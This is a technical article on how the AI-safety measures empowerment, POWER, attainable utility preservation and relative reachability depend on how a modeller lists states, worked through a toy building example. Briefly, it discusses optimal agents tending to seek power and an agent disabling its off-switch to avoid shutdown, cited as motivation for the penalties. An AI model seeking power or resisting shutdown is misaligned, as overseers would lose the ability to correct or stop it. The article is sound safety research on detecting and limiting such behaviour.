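# How Empowerment, Attainable Utility and Reachability Depend on the Choice of States

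## The measures and the choice of states

Artificial intelligence researchers have developed several formulas for how much an agent can do from its current situation. An agent can be a robot, a program or a person in a simulation, as long as it chooses actions that have consequences. For example, a robot in an open hall can get to more places than a robot in a locked cupboard, and these formulas express that difference as a number.

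Four such measures recur in work on AI safety. Empowerment and POWER score a position. The attainable utility penalty and relative reachability score an action by how much it changes what the agent could do next. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for measuring power. The first is that optimal agents tend to acquire power under a wide range of objectives, so noticing an AI system amassing power requires a way to measure it. The second is that people may lose control to AI systems through many small, unremarkable transfers, so someone should track how much power people retain. The two penalties came from a concern about side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room because nobody told it to avoid the vase.

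Each of the four formulas applies to a model of the world, not to the world directly, and the model starts from a list of states that somebody wrote.

### The model and a small example

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which runs in discrete time steps. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, the probability of moving to each next state $s'$. A full MDP also has a reward function $r$, which gives each state a number, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal value $V^*_r(s)$ is the largest expected total of discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from $s$. Measures of power mostly start from a rewardless MDP, which leaves out the reward function, because they concern what the agent could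 do whatever its task.

One example is a small building in which an agent stands in a hallway between two rooms, L and R. If the agent does nothing, a moving floor carries it into R, but it can also step into L. Room L has one exit, which leads to outcome x. Room R has two exits, so the agent can choose between outcomes y and z. Once it reaches an outcome, it stays there for good. The model therefore has six states: the hallway, the two rooms and the three outcomes. Most people would say that R leaves the agent with more power, because R offers two outcomes and L offers one.

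### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They were looking for something that animals, people and game players all seem to seek when they have no particular goal. Their examples were status among chimpanzees, money, and the number of available moves in Othello. On their account, an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no control.

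The formula treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. An action goes in, and a sensor reading comes out later. The mutual information $I(A;S')$ is the average number of bits that the reading $S'$ reveals about the action $A$. It depends on how often the agent uses each action, so the definition takes the best case over all ways $p(a)$ of mixing them:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

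Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. $A$ can be one action or a sequence of $n$ actions chosen in advance, and $S'$ is the reading after the last action.

When every action has a certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable sensor states within reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in *Empowerment*. This capacity is the maximum mutual information, which equals the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. In a deterministic world the second term is zero, and the first is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent on an infinite grid that can step in four directions or stay put. Two steps allow 25 action sequences, but these end in only 13 different cells, so the two-step empowerment is $\log_2 13$, about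 3.70 bits. In the building, one step from room L gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and one step from room R gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

With noise the measure is no longer a count. Suppose each exit of room R misfires one time in ten and sends the agent to the other outcome. Both outcomes are still reachable, but the reading is now a less reliable sign of the action, and the capacity drops from 1 bit to about 0.53. (This case has a closed formula, one bit minus the entropy of a one-in-ten event. Less symmetrical ones need an iterative procedure, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.)

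Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this "potential" empowerment and distinguishes it from "effective" empowerment, the information that a particular set of behaviours actually transmits. An agent that always leaves room R for y has zero effective empowerment there, but the room's potential empowerment is still one bit.

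Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) objected in *Conservative Agency* that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding", meaning the way the actions are described. The problem cannot be duplicate actions, since a second action with exactly the same effect as the first adds nothing to the capacity. The number of steps does matter. From the hallway, the agent can choose between two rooms in one step, for 1 bit, and among three outcomes in two steps, for about 1.58 bits. The same passage reappears in Turner's (2022) dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, but there the complaint is about the arbitrary horizon instead.

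### POWER

Empowerment doesn't take goals into account, which can make it misleading. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct cases in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment chooses an interface with broad influence over things irrelevant to every goal the person might have, rather than one that would let the person attain all of those goals.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the other end. They take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, let a reward function stand for a goal, and average over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

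$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\,\big].$$

This measure starts from the average of the best attainable value, which Turner and colleagues correct in two ways. They subtract $r(s)$ because the agent has no control over already being in $s$. They also multiply by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ because total value usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This factor turns the sum over all future steps into a weighted average reward per step.

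A common choice for the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, or reward prior, is an IID prior, which draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, here the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. From room L the agent collects $r(x)$ at every later step, so the discounted total after the first step is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r(x)$. The factor $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ cancels, so POWER is the expected value of $r(x)$, which is 1/2. From room R an agent that knows its reward function goes to whichever of y and z has the higher reward, so POWER is the expected value of the larger of two uniform draws. The chance that all $n$ draws fall below $t$ is $t^n$, so the expected maximum is $\int_0^1 (1-t^n)\,dt = n/(n+1)$, which is 2/3 for two draws.

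Turner and colleagues report the same 1/2 for a terminal state and 2/3 for a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places. Their example also has an intermediate state, where the agent can stay put for ever or shuttle back and forth to a neighbour, but cannot settle at the neighbour. That state's POWER is $(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{2}\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which tends to 7/12 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. So POWER depends on how long the agent can enjoy an outcome as well as whether it can get there. It also depends on reliability. With the misfiring exits in room R, the agent gets the better outcome nine times in ten and the worse one otherwise, and POWER falls from 0.667 to 0.633, much less than empowerment does.

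### The two penalties

The attainable utility of a reward function is how well the agent could do by that function if it pursued it from here on. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli built a penalty out of changes in it, as part of a method they call attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer picks auxiliary reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, which need have nothing to do with the agent's task. Write $Q_r(s,a)$ for the best value attainable by $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ for the "no-op", the action of doing nothing. Then

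$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lvert\, Q_{r_i}(s,a) - Q_{r_i}(s,\varnothing) \,\big\rvert .$$

The agent is trained on its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty, which is usually first divided by a scale such as the total $\sum_i Q_{r_i}(s,\varnothing)$. The auxiliary functions can be quite arbitrary. The original gridworld experiments used 30 functions as standard, each giving every state a random number between 0 and 1, and as few as five were enough to produce the careful behaviour.

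In the building, doing nothing leads to R, so stepping into L has a price. Let an auxiliary function pay once, on arrival at a final outcome, without discounting. Entering L then makes $r(x)$ attainable, and doing nothing makes $\max(r(y), r(z))$ attainable. The gap between two numbers is twice the larger one minus their sum, and the largest of all three rewards averages 3/4, so the expected penalty for each auxiliary function is

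$$2\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

(If rewards recur forever, multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives the same figure in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.) With a long list of auxiliary functions, the attainable utility of doing nothing averages 2/3, so dividing by the scale turns 1/3 into about 1/2.

The 1/3 is the sum of 1/4 from cases where R would have been better and 1/12 from cases where x is better than both y and z, so that entering L is an improvement. Penalizing an improvement looks odd, but Turner defends it with the example of an agent that expects to be shut down if it does nothing. Disabling the off-switch raises this agent's attainable utility for almost every reward function, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The losses-only variant failed this test in the experiments.

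Relative reachability does count losses alone, and it counts them state by state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, were dissatisfied with an older penalty based on whether the agent could still get back to some reference state. That penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a robot that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking another ninety-nine. Their replacement starts from the reachability of a state $u$ from a state $s$:

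$$\text{reach}(s;u) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(s;u)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(s;u)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $s$ to $u$. With $\gamma_r = 1$ this is simply the best achievable probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in $s$ when one might have been in a baseline state $b$ is the average loss:

$$d_{RR}(s;b) = \frac{1}{\lvert S\rvert}\sum_{u \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(b;u) - \text{reach}(s;u),\, 0\big).$$

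Krakovna and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can itself create perverse incentives. If $b$ is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people's irreversible acts. In their sushi-bar gridworld, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If $b$ is the state that would have come about had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards and let it break. They choose the "stepwise" baseline, already part of AUP, which compares the last action with doing nothing at that step alone. In the hallway, this baseline is room R.

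The agent can reach y and z from R but not from L. It can reach x only from L, but the truncation at zero discards that gain. Averaged over the three final outcomes, the loss is $(0+1+1)/3 = 2/3$. The formula as Krakovna and colleagues wrote it averages over all six states. Room R also becomes unreachable once the agent is in L, which adds a third loss, and the hallway is unreachable either way, so the loss for the same step in the same building is $3/6 = 1/2$.

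| | Room L | Room R |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable final outcomes | 1 | 2 |
| Empowerment, one step | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| POWER, IID uniform rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Expected AUP penalty for entering, per auxiliary function | 1/3 | 0 |
| Relative reachability penalty for entering, over final outcomes | 2/3 | 0 |

If each auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular state and 0 otherwise, attainable utility becomes reachability, and the two penalties' definitions differ only in how they treat gains and in their normalisation. They differ more in the computation involved, because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, whereas AUP requires only the values for the auxiliary reward functions on its list.

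### Why R scores higher

All the measures favour R over L, but *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a reason for caution in reading this as a plain fact about the building. It compares positions by the whole set of futures that an agent can bring about from each. One position is at least as powerful as another if its set contains the other's or, equivalently, if the agent can do at least as well from it under every possible utility function. This comparison needs no prior over goals. POWER and empowerment each compress the set of futures into one number, and these numbers must agree on the ordering wherever one set contains the other but can disagree everywhere else.

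Neither room's set of final outcomes contains the other's. R offers y and z but not x, so an agent that cares only about x is better off in L. Measures that rank R higher do so by counting outcomes or averaging over goals. Both methods need a list of separate items, which the building example assumed.

### From the world to the list of states

Several layers lie between a real building and a list like "x, y, z". The lowest layer consists of microstates, which are complete physical descriptions down to the position of every particle. A camera or other sensor turns a microstate into an observation, and a vast number of microstates give the same observation. The modeller then groups observations, sometimes together with the history that led to them, into the states of the MDP. The top layer may consist of features, such as "the vase is intact", which many states share. The state representation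 is the rule that determines which situations count as the same state.

The measures are defined at different layers. Klyubin and colleagues' empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its later sensor readings. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the state the agent seeks to control. The original full-state definition is the special case in which the matrix selects every component. POWER and relative reachability, as defined above, are defined over states, while auxiliary reward functions may refer to states or to features.

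The theory of MDPs gives only partial guidance on how to choose states. According to Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a state must have the Markov property, which means it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Within that limit, a state can be a raw sensor reading or a symbolic description of the objects in a room, and they call the choice "more art than science". One of their examples is a can-collecting robot whose battery charge has just two levels, high and low, though a real battery has many more. The Markov property rules out lists of states that are too coarse to predict what happens next, but it allows lists that are finer than anyone needs. For example, a modeller could add the permanent colour of the carpet to every state and still have a valid MDP.

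A modeller can change the list of states in three ways. Relabelling gives each state its own new name. If x becomes "garage" and y becomes "garden", none of the scores above changes, provided the modeller also renames the states in the reward functions. Splitting, or refinement, replaces one state with several. If outcome y is a room with a lamp in it, the modeller might replace y with "y with the lamp on" and "y with the lamp off". Merging, or coarse-graining, replaces several states with one. If the modeller sees no reason to distinguish y from z and writes a single outcome for both, room R then has an empowerment of 0 bits and a POWER of 1/2, the same as room L, even though its doors have not changed.

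Merging some states is plainly legitimate. Computer scientists use a test called bisimulation to check whether states behave alike. One can also require representation invariance, which means that a measure keeps its value under any list of states that still separates situations of different true worth. But the formulas include no such safeguard. Empowerment depends on the list through which readings count as different, POWER through a prior that assigns each state its own reward, and AUP through random auxiliary functions that do the same. Relative reachability uses the list explicitly, summing over the states and dividing by their number, $\lvert S\rvert$.

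The difficulty also arises outside toy buildings. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) applies empowerment to an agent that edits its own internal model of the world, treating edits as actions. Its exact measure counts two versions of the model as different results even when they differ only in syntax and lead to identical behaviour. To avoid this, the paper compares versions only by the goals they allow the agent to achieve, so somebody has to supply the goals.

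The misfiring exits in room R also lowered the scores, as they should, because an agent with unreliable exits can do less. Merging y and z lowered the scores too, even though every exit worked. A reader who sees only the final number can't tell these two cases apart, and so has to determine how much of any such score comes from the world and how much from the encoding.

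## Testing a score by splitting one state into copies

One way to test a power score is to re-encode the same world and compute the score again. The simplest re-encoding lists one outcome several times. Suppose that outcome x, behind room L, is a storeroom with three identical coat pegs, and that the agent hangs its key on one of them when it arrives. One modeller lists a single outcome, "in the storeroom", while another lists three, one for each peg. Both describe the same building, so unless the choice of peg matters to someone, both should find that R leaves the agent with more power than L. Under empowerment and POWER, however, they reach opposite conclusions, and the two penalties also change.

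### How to run the test

The test replaces an outcome $x$ with $k$ copies, $x_1, \dots, x_k$. Each copy has the same future as the original, so a permanent outcome becomes $k$ permanent outcomes. The modeller must also redefine the transitions into $x$, and can do so in two ways.

Selectable copies are copies that the agent can choose between. Splitting $x$ into $k$ selectable copies replaces every action $a$ that could lead to $x$ with $k$ actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, where $a_i$ leads to $x_i$ with the same probability that $a$ led to $x$. The pegs are selectable if the agent picks which peg to use.

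Random copies are duplicates among which chance decides. The actions stay as they were, and the probability of reaching x is shared out among the copies:

$$P(x_i \mid s,a) = q_i\, P(x \mid s,a), \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1,$$

where the shares $q_i$ do not depend on what the agent does. A lamp that a faulty timer leaves on or off makes random copies of the room it hangs in.

The next step is to recompute everything that depended on the old list, including the sensor readings, the reward prior, the auxiliary reward functions and the divisor $\lvert S \rvert$, and then compare the rankings. Raising every score by the same amount does little harm, but the score fails the test if a different room now ranks first.

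It is best to split one outcome at a time, because splitting all outcomes equally hides the fault. If each of the three outcomes in the building gets $m$ selectable copies, room L has $\log_2 m$ bits of empowerment and room R has $\log_2 2m$, so they still differ by exactly one bit. The relative reachability penalty for entering L, averaged over final outcomes, is $2m/3m$, the same 2/3 as before the split.

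In models too large for exact answers, sampling noise can look like a failed test. Turner shows that, for POWER with rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that an average over $n$ sampled reward functions misses the true value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. One of the shifts below is only 0.05, so each estimate should be within 0.025 of the true value. Getting that close with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 reward functions. With the 30 auxiliary functions that Turner and colleagues used for the AUP penalty, the standard error in the building would be about 0.04.

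### Copies the agent can choose among

Split x into three selectable copies. Room L now has three exits with certain results, and room R still has two.

If the sensor registers the whole state, the empowerment of L is $\log_2 k$. This is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings reachable from L, because every exit has a deterministic result. With three copies, L has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for R. A sensor that could not tell the pegs apart would still give L 0 bits.

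For POWER, the IID prior draws a separate uniform reward for each copy, and the agent goes to the copy with the highest reward. The POWER of L is therefore the expected maximum of $k$ uniform draws, which is $k/(k+1)$. With three copies, L scores 3/4 and R scores 2/3. Under both measures, the two rooms tie at two copies, and L scores higher with three or more. More generally, $n+1$ copies of one outcome score higher than $n$ different outcomes.

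The same effect occurs with distributions other than the uniform one, because the expected maximum rises with every extra independent draw unless the distribution is concentrated on a single value. Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem that compares states without fixing a prior. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled version of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under at least half of the ways of permuting any bounded prior among the states. In the original building the theorem favours R, because swapping x with y turns L's single future into one of R's. Once x has three copies, L's futures include a relabelled version of R's, so the theorem favours L. Splitting x also changes the agent's expected behaviour. Under the IID prior, each final outcome is equally likely to be the best one for a patient agent in the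 hallway, so the chance that the agent should enter L rises from 1/3 to 3/5.

A worked example in Turner's dissertation shows how copying a state changes the prior over rewards. An agent chooses among three states. Two have uniform rewards, and the reward of the third falls below $v$ with probability $v^2$. POWER is 4/5, the same as for four states with uniform rewards, because $v^2$ is also the probability that the better of two uniform draws falls below $v$. Splitting a state into two selectable copies therefore amounts to assuming that its reward tends to be higher, and so that agents are more likely to want it.

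The AUP penalty for entering L is the average gap between the best of the copies of x and the better of y and z. The calculation is the same as for a single x, except that the best copy of x now averages $k/(k+1)$ and the largest of all $k+2$ draws averages $(k+2)/(k+3)$. The expected penalty for each auxiliary function is therefore

$$2\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+3} - \frac{k}{k+1} - \frac{2}{3}.$$

For one copy this gives 1/3, and for three it gives 1/4. It does not keep falling, however:

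| Copies of x | Part from losses | Part from gains | Penalty for entering L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.190 | 0.248 |
| 10 | 0.014 | 0.256 | 0.270 |
| Very many | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. With many copies of x, almost every auxiliary function favours L, so the penalty for entering L returns to about its one-copy value, but now because of gains instead of losses. A tester who compared only the totals for one copy and a thousand would wrongly conclude that the AUP penalty had passed. With two copies, both rooms have a POWER of 2/3, yet the penalty for entering L is 4/15 because individual auxiliary functions still favour one room or the other.

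Relative reachability counts only losses. Splitting one state into $k$ copies increases the number of final outcomes from three to $k+2$, so the penalty for entering L becomes $2/(k+2)$, even though entering L still cuts the agent off from y and z. With three copies, the penalty falls from 2/3 to 2/5, or from 3/6 to 3/8 over the full list of states.

L may deserve the higher score in the selectable test, because an agent that can pick its peg controls something that an agent without pegs does not. If the pegs were three different medicines, few people would object to counting them. The selectable test therefore depends on first judging that the copies do not differ in any way that matters. (*MDPs are not subjective* maintains that the agent's encoding determines how many copies there are.) A test with random copies depends less on that judgement, because the copies give the agent no new choice.

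### Copies that chance picks

Suppose x is unchanged, but the other two outcomes, y and z, each include a faulty lamp. Choosing y now leads to "y with the lamp on" or "y with the lamp off", each with probability 1/2, and choosing z works the same way. The agent can still choose between y and z with complete reliability.

The empowerment of R stays at 1 bit. The reading now has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of uncertainty, but 1 bit remains once the action is known, because the lamp is still a coin toss. The same holds for any random copies. Write $O$ for the original outcome and $J$ for the copy that chance picks. Then

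$$I(A; O, J) = I(A; O) + I(A; J \mid O) = I(A; O),$$

since $J$ reveals nothing about the action to someone who already knows the outcome.

POWER does change. The IID prior draws a separate reward for each of the four copies, and the agent can only choose between two lotteries. Each lottery is worth the mean of two uniform draws. Such a mean falls below $t$ with probability $F(t) = 2t^2$ for $t$ up to 1/2 and $F(t) = 1 - 2(1-t)^2$ above that. The two lotteries are independent, so both fall below $t$ with probability $F(t)^2$, and

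$$\text{POWER}(R) = 1 - \int_0^1 F(t)^2\,dt = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{40} + \frac{43}{120}\right) = \frac{37}{60} \approx 0.617 .$$

Multiplying the distributions of independent options in this way is a method that Turner proves for POWER in general.

The drop from 2/3 to 37/60 comes from averaging. The mean of two draws is usually nearer the middle than a single draw, so an agent gains less by choosing the better outcome. With $k$ random copies per outcome, the POWER of R is roughly $\tfrac12 + 1/\sqrt{12\pi k}$, or about 0.55 for ten copies and 0.52 for a hundred. As $k$ grows, it approaches 1/2, the POWER of room L, although R still has two working exits and L has one.

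By comparison, exits that misfire one time in ten reduce the POWER of R to 0.633. So a room with perfect exits and two recorded lamps scores lower than the same room with faulty exits and no lamps. Empowerment ranks the two correctly, with 1 bit for the room with perfect exits and 0.53 bits for the one with faulty exits. Random copies can also reverse the order of two rooms within one model. A room with three reliable exits normally has a POWER of 3/4, but if each exit leads to one of three copies with equal probability, its POWER falls to about 0.64, below that of a room with two plain exits.

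Turner distinguishes the states an agent can be sure of reaching in one step from those it might reach. When the agent cares only about the next step, POWER is at least the expected maximum over the sure states and at most the expected maximum over the possible ones. In R, the agent can be sure of reaching whichever of the four copies it selects, so POWER is 4/5. When the four copies come from two lamps, the agent might reach each one but cannot be sure of it, so 4/5 is only an upper bound, and POWER is 37/60.

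The AUP penalty for entering L falls from 1/3 to 7/24, about 0.29, when the lamps go into y and z. If x also gets a lamp, the penalty is 7/30. With a hundred random copies of every outcome, it is about 0.03, because every auxiliary function then values all three lotteries at close to 1/2. Dividing by the usual scale, the attainable utility of doing nothing, does not help because that is also close to 1/2. An agent that trains on a richly detailed list of states with random auxiliary functions could therefore throw away options with almost no penalty. The problem comes from drawing a separate reward for each copy. If an auxiliary function gives a room the same reward whether its lamp is on or off, the penalty stays at 1/3.

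Relative reachability also falls, but for a different reason. The agent in R can reach "y with the lamp on" with probability at most 1/2. Entering L therefore loses 1/2 for each of four outcomes, and averaging this total of 2 over the list of five gives a penalty of 2/5. This happens to match the result for three selectable copies of x.

| | Original list | x as three selectable copies | y and z each as two random copies |
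|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment of L and R (bits) | 0 and 1 | 1.58 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| POWER of L and R | 0.50 and 0.67 | 0.75 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.62 |
| AUP penalty for entering L | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Relative reachability penalty for entering L, over final outcomes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

### Copies of the current state

A modeller might instead split the hallway where the agent stands, say by recording which of three posters hangs on its wall. This changes neither the hallway's empowerment nor its POWER. Empowerment depends on where the actions lead, and they lead to the same places from every copy. For POWER, the value that remains after subtracting the current state's own reward is

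$$V^*_r(s) - r(s) = \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*_r(s').$$

Only later states appear on the right-hand side, so all three copies of the hallway get the same result. The current reward appears in both terms of the AUP penalty, so it cancels.

This holds because the agent cannot go back to the hallway. If it could wait there or return, it might also end up in the copies, and the results for selectable or random copies would apply. Relative reachability is also an exception because it averages over the entire list, so three posters in a hallway that the agent cannot re-enter still lower the penalty for entering L from 3/6 to 3/8.

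The penalties compare two positions, so they can also fail when an action takes the agent from one copy to another. Suppose that doing nothing leaves the agent for good in "y with the lamp on", and that pressing a switch leaves it for good in "y with the lamp off". Both positions have 0 bits of empowerment and a POWER of 1/2. But the average gap between two independent uniform rewards is 1/3, so AUP penalizes pressing the switch as much as it penalized entering L in the original building. Turner proves that this is unavoidable when the auxiliary functions come from a continuous distribution. The expected penalty is then a true distance, which is zero only if the action and the no-op lead to exactly the same distribution over states. The penalty becomes negligible for a patient agent that can flip the switch back in one step. When the switch can't be flipped back, relative reachability also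 penalizes pressing it, because one copy becomes unreachable.

### How relative reachability weights the states

Relative reachability gives every state on the list equal weight, so a group of states counts for more if the modeller describes it in more detail. Suppose the agent can reach all ten states in a model, and an action permanently cuts off two of them. The penalty is 2/10, or 0.20. If the modeller replaces each lost state with ten selectable copies, the action cuts off 20 of 28 states, and the penalty is 0.71. If the modeller instead splits each of the other eight states into ten selectable copies, the action cuts off 2 of 82, and the penalty is 0.02.

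A designer can cancel part of this effect by retuning the multiplier on the penalty, but no multiplier can restore the order of two actions once splitting has reversed it. Suppose a second action cuts off three of the other eight states. On the original list its penalty is 0.30, more than the first action's 0.20. After each state that the first action cuts off is split into ten copies, the second action's penalty falls to 3/28, about 0.11, and the first action's rises to about 0.71.

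A modeller can easily produce this effect by accident. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) works through a model with two vases and four states, one for each combination of broken and whole. Breaking the first vase rules out both states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Suppose a modeller also records which of ten directions the first vase faces while it is whole, and the agent can turn it freely. There are now 20 states with that vase whole and two with it broken, so the penalty for breaking it rises to 20/22, or 0.91. Suppose another modeller ignores direction but records which of ten equally likely patterns the shards form when only the first vase is broken, which gives 13 states. Breaking the vase still rules out the two states in which it is whole. It also rules out nine of the ten shard patterns,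 each of which had a one-in-ten chance, so the total loss is 2.9 and the penalty falls to 2.9/13, or 0.22.

Random copies lower the penalty here because the agent can drop the vase only once. If it could glue the vase back together and drop it again as often as it liked, it could eventually produce any pattern, and undiscounted reachability would count the patterns as if the agent could choose among them.

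In an early form of the measure, Krakovna and colleagues added up the losses without dividing by the number of states. This avoids dilution, since refining the eight unaffected states leaves the penalty at 2, but refining the lost states still raises it to 20.

### Similarity between states as a repair

Krakovna and colleagues also define a more general reachability for large state spaces, where an agent may be unable to reach a given state exactly but able to reach one much like it. It needs a distance $\delta$ between states. In its undiscounted form,

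$$\text{reach}_\delta(s;u) = \max_\pi \lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\delta(s_t^\pi,\,u)}\big],$$

where $s_t^\pi$ is the agent's state after $t$ steps of policy $\pi$. The agent gets full credit for ending up at distance zero from the target $u$ and less credit the further away it ends up. If $\delta$ is zero between a state and itself and infinite otherwise, the formula gives back ordinary reachability.

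Setting the distance between copies to zero solves some of the problems above. Switching the lamp off no longer incurs a penalty, because the agent is at distance zero from the copy it gave up. The agent in R can also fully reach "y with the lamp on", because reaching the other copy counts the same.

The similarity function does not correct the weights, because the penalty formula still sums over every state and divides by $\lvert S\rvert$. The ten-state example therefore still gives 0.71 and 0.02. With random copies, the similarity function can also overshoot. When y and z each had a lamp, entering L lost half of each of four outcomes, out of five in total, so the penalty was 0.40. Under the similarity function, entering L loses all of those four outcomes, and the penalty rises to 0.80, which is above the original 0.67.

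Two of Krakovna and colleagues' suggestions for future work bear on the weights, although they had other purposes in mind. One is to give each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people value access to some states more than others. The other is to compute the penalty over a set of representative states, to save computation. Either could cancel the copies if used together with the similarity function. For example, each state could get the weight

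$$w_u = \frac{1}{\sum_{v \in S} e^{-\delta(u,v)}},$$

with the weighted losses divided by the total weight. A state with no near neighbours has a weight of 1, and ten exact copies have a weight of 1/10 each. In the ten-state example the penalty is then 0.20 under every refinement, whether the copies are selectable or random.

All of this requires a distance $\delta$ that is zero between copies and positive between different outcomes. Someone has to choose both the distance and its unit. The unit matters because $e^{-\delta}$ is 0.90 at a distance of 0.1 but 0.37 at a distance of 1. A careless choice of distance would bring the problem back. For example, if $\delta$ counted the pixels that differ between camera images, switching off a lamp could count as a bigger change than breaking a vase.

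Computer scientists have tried to derive such distances from the MDP itself. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) opens with a grid world placed next to an exact copy of itself, which doubles the number of states but adds no new behaviour. It looks for distances that are zero between states whose behaviour is indistinguishable. The metrics in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012) are zero only between states that pass the bisimulation test, and they stay small if the probabilities of two such states become slightly different. They therefore suit near-copies, such as a peg that is a little harder to reach.

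These distances take the reward function as given, but measures of power mostly leave it out. In the building without rewards, x, y and z all behave alike, since each lasts for ever. A distance based on behaviour alone would be zero between any two of them, and entering L would carry no penalty. Something must therefore mark x as different from y before the distance can work. Bisimulation metrics were also hard to compute. According to *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, they had so far been impractical in large state spaces, where Krakovna and colleagues wanted to use similarity, because they required enumerating every state.

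### Reading a failed test

Full-state empowerment can fail this test only on copies that the agent can choose between. In that case, the readings include a distinction that the agent controls, and the person using the score has to decide whether that distinction matters. If it does, the score hasn't really failed, and the finer list of states was the better one.

POWER's failure on random copies is harder to justify, because the agent has neither gained nor lost a choice. The score changes because the reward prior treats two descriptions of one outcome as unrelated goals. Selectable copies raise POWER and random copies lower it, so a model with both may show little net change, and testers should test each kind separately. A low POWER score in a very detailed model may mean only that chance determines most of the details.

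Modellers should split the AUP total into gains and losses before comparing it across lists of states. If the total changes when the auxiliary functions are drawn at random over states, but stays the same when each function gives all copies the same reward, the modeller should change the auxiliary set and can keep the list of states. If a relative reachability penalty changes when the modeller splits states that the action did not affect, the problem is in the penalty's weights, and a better distance measure will not fix it.

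The number of copies needed to reverse the ranking is also worth recording. In the building it took three, so L and R were close enough that one modeller's choice to distinguish the coat pegs could decide between them. If R had offered a hundred outcomes, the storeroom would have needed a hundred and one pegs to reverse the ranking.

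## Choosing what the sensors distinguish

The coat pegs raise the empowerment of room L only if the agent's sensor distinguishes one peg from another. For empowerment, choosing the states therefore largely means choosing a sensor. The modeller decides which results give different readings and which starting situations count as the same. Making the readings of the results coarser can never raise a state's empowerment. Treating more starting situations as the same can't raise the average, but it can raise the score of an individual state.

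### Renaming and duplicating

Renaming readings or actions one to one does not change empowerment, because mutual information depends only on how often the agent takes each action and how likely each reading is after that action.

Adding a duplicate action does not change empowerment. Suppose action $a'$ has exactly the same effects as action $a$, and let $B$ be $A$ with $a$ and $a'$ treated as one action. The reading depends on $A$ only through $B$, so $I(A;S') = I(B;S')$. Every mix of actions from the longer list has the same mutual information as some mix from the shorter list, so the maximum is the same for both. Adding an action that tosses a coin between two existing actions does not raise the maximum either. If the agent tossed the coin itself and then took one of the two actions, each reading would be as frequent as before, and knowing the action would reduce uncertainty about the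 reading at least as much.

### Coarser readings of the results

A coarser sensor applies a many-to-one rule to the fine reading $S'$ and reports only the result, $Z = f(S')$. For example, it might report the floor of a building instead of the room. Information theorists have a general result about this, the data-processing inequality: no processing of a reading can add information about what caused it. The proof takes one line. Because $Z$ follows from $S'$, adding it to $S'$ adds nothing, so

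$$I(A;S') = I(A;S',Z) = I(A;Z) + I(A;S' \mid Z) \;\ge\; I(A;Z).$$

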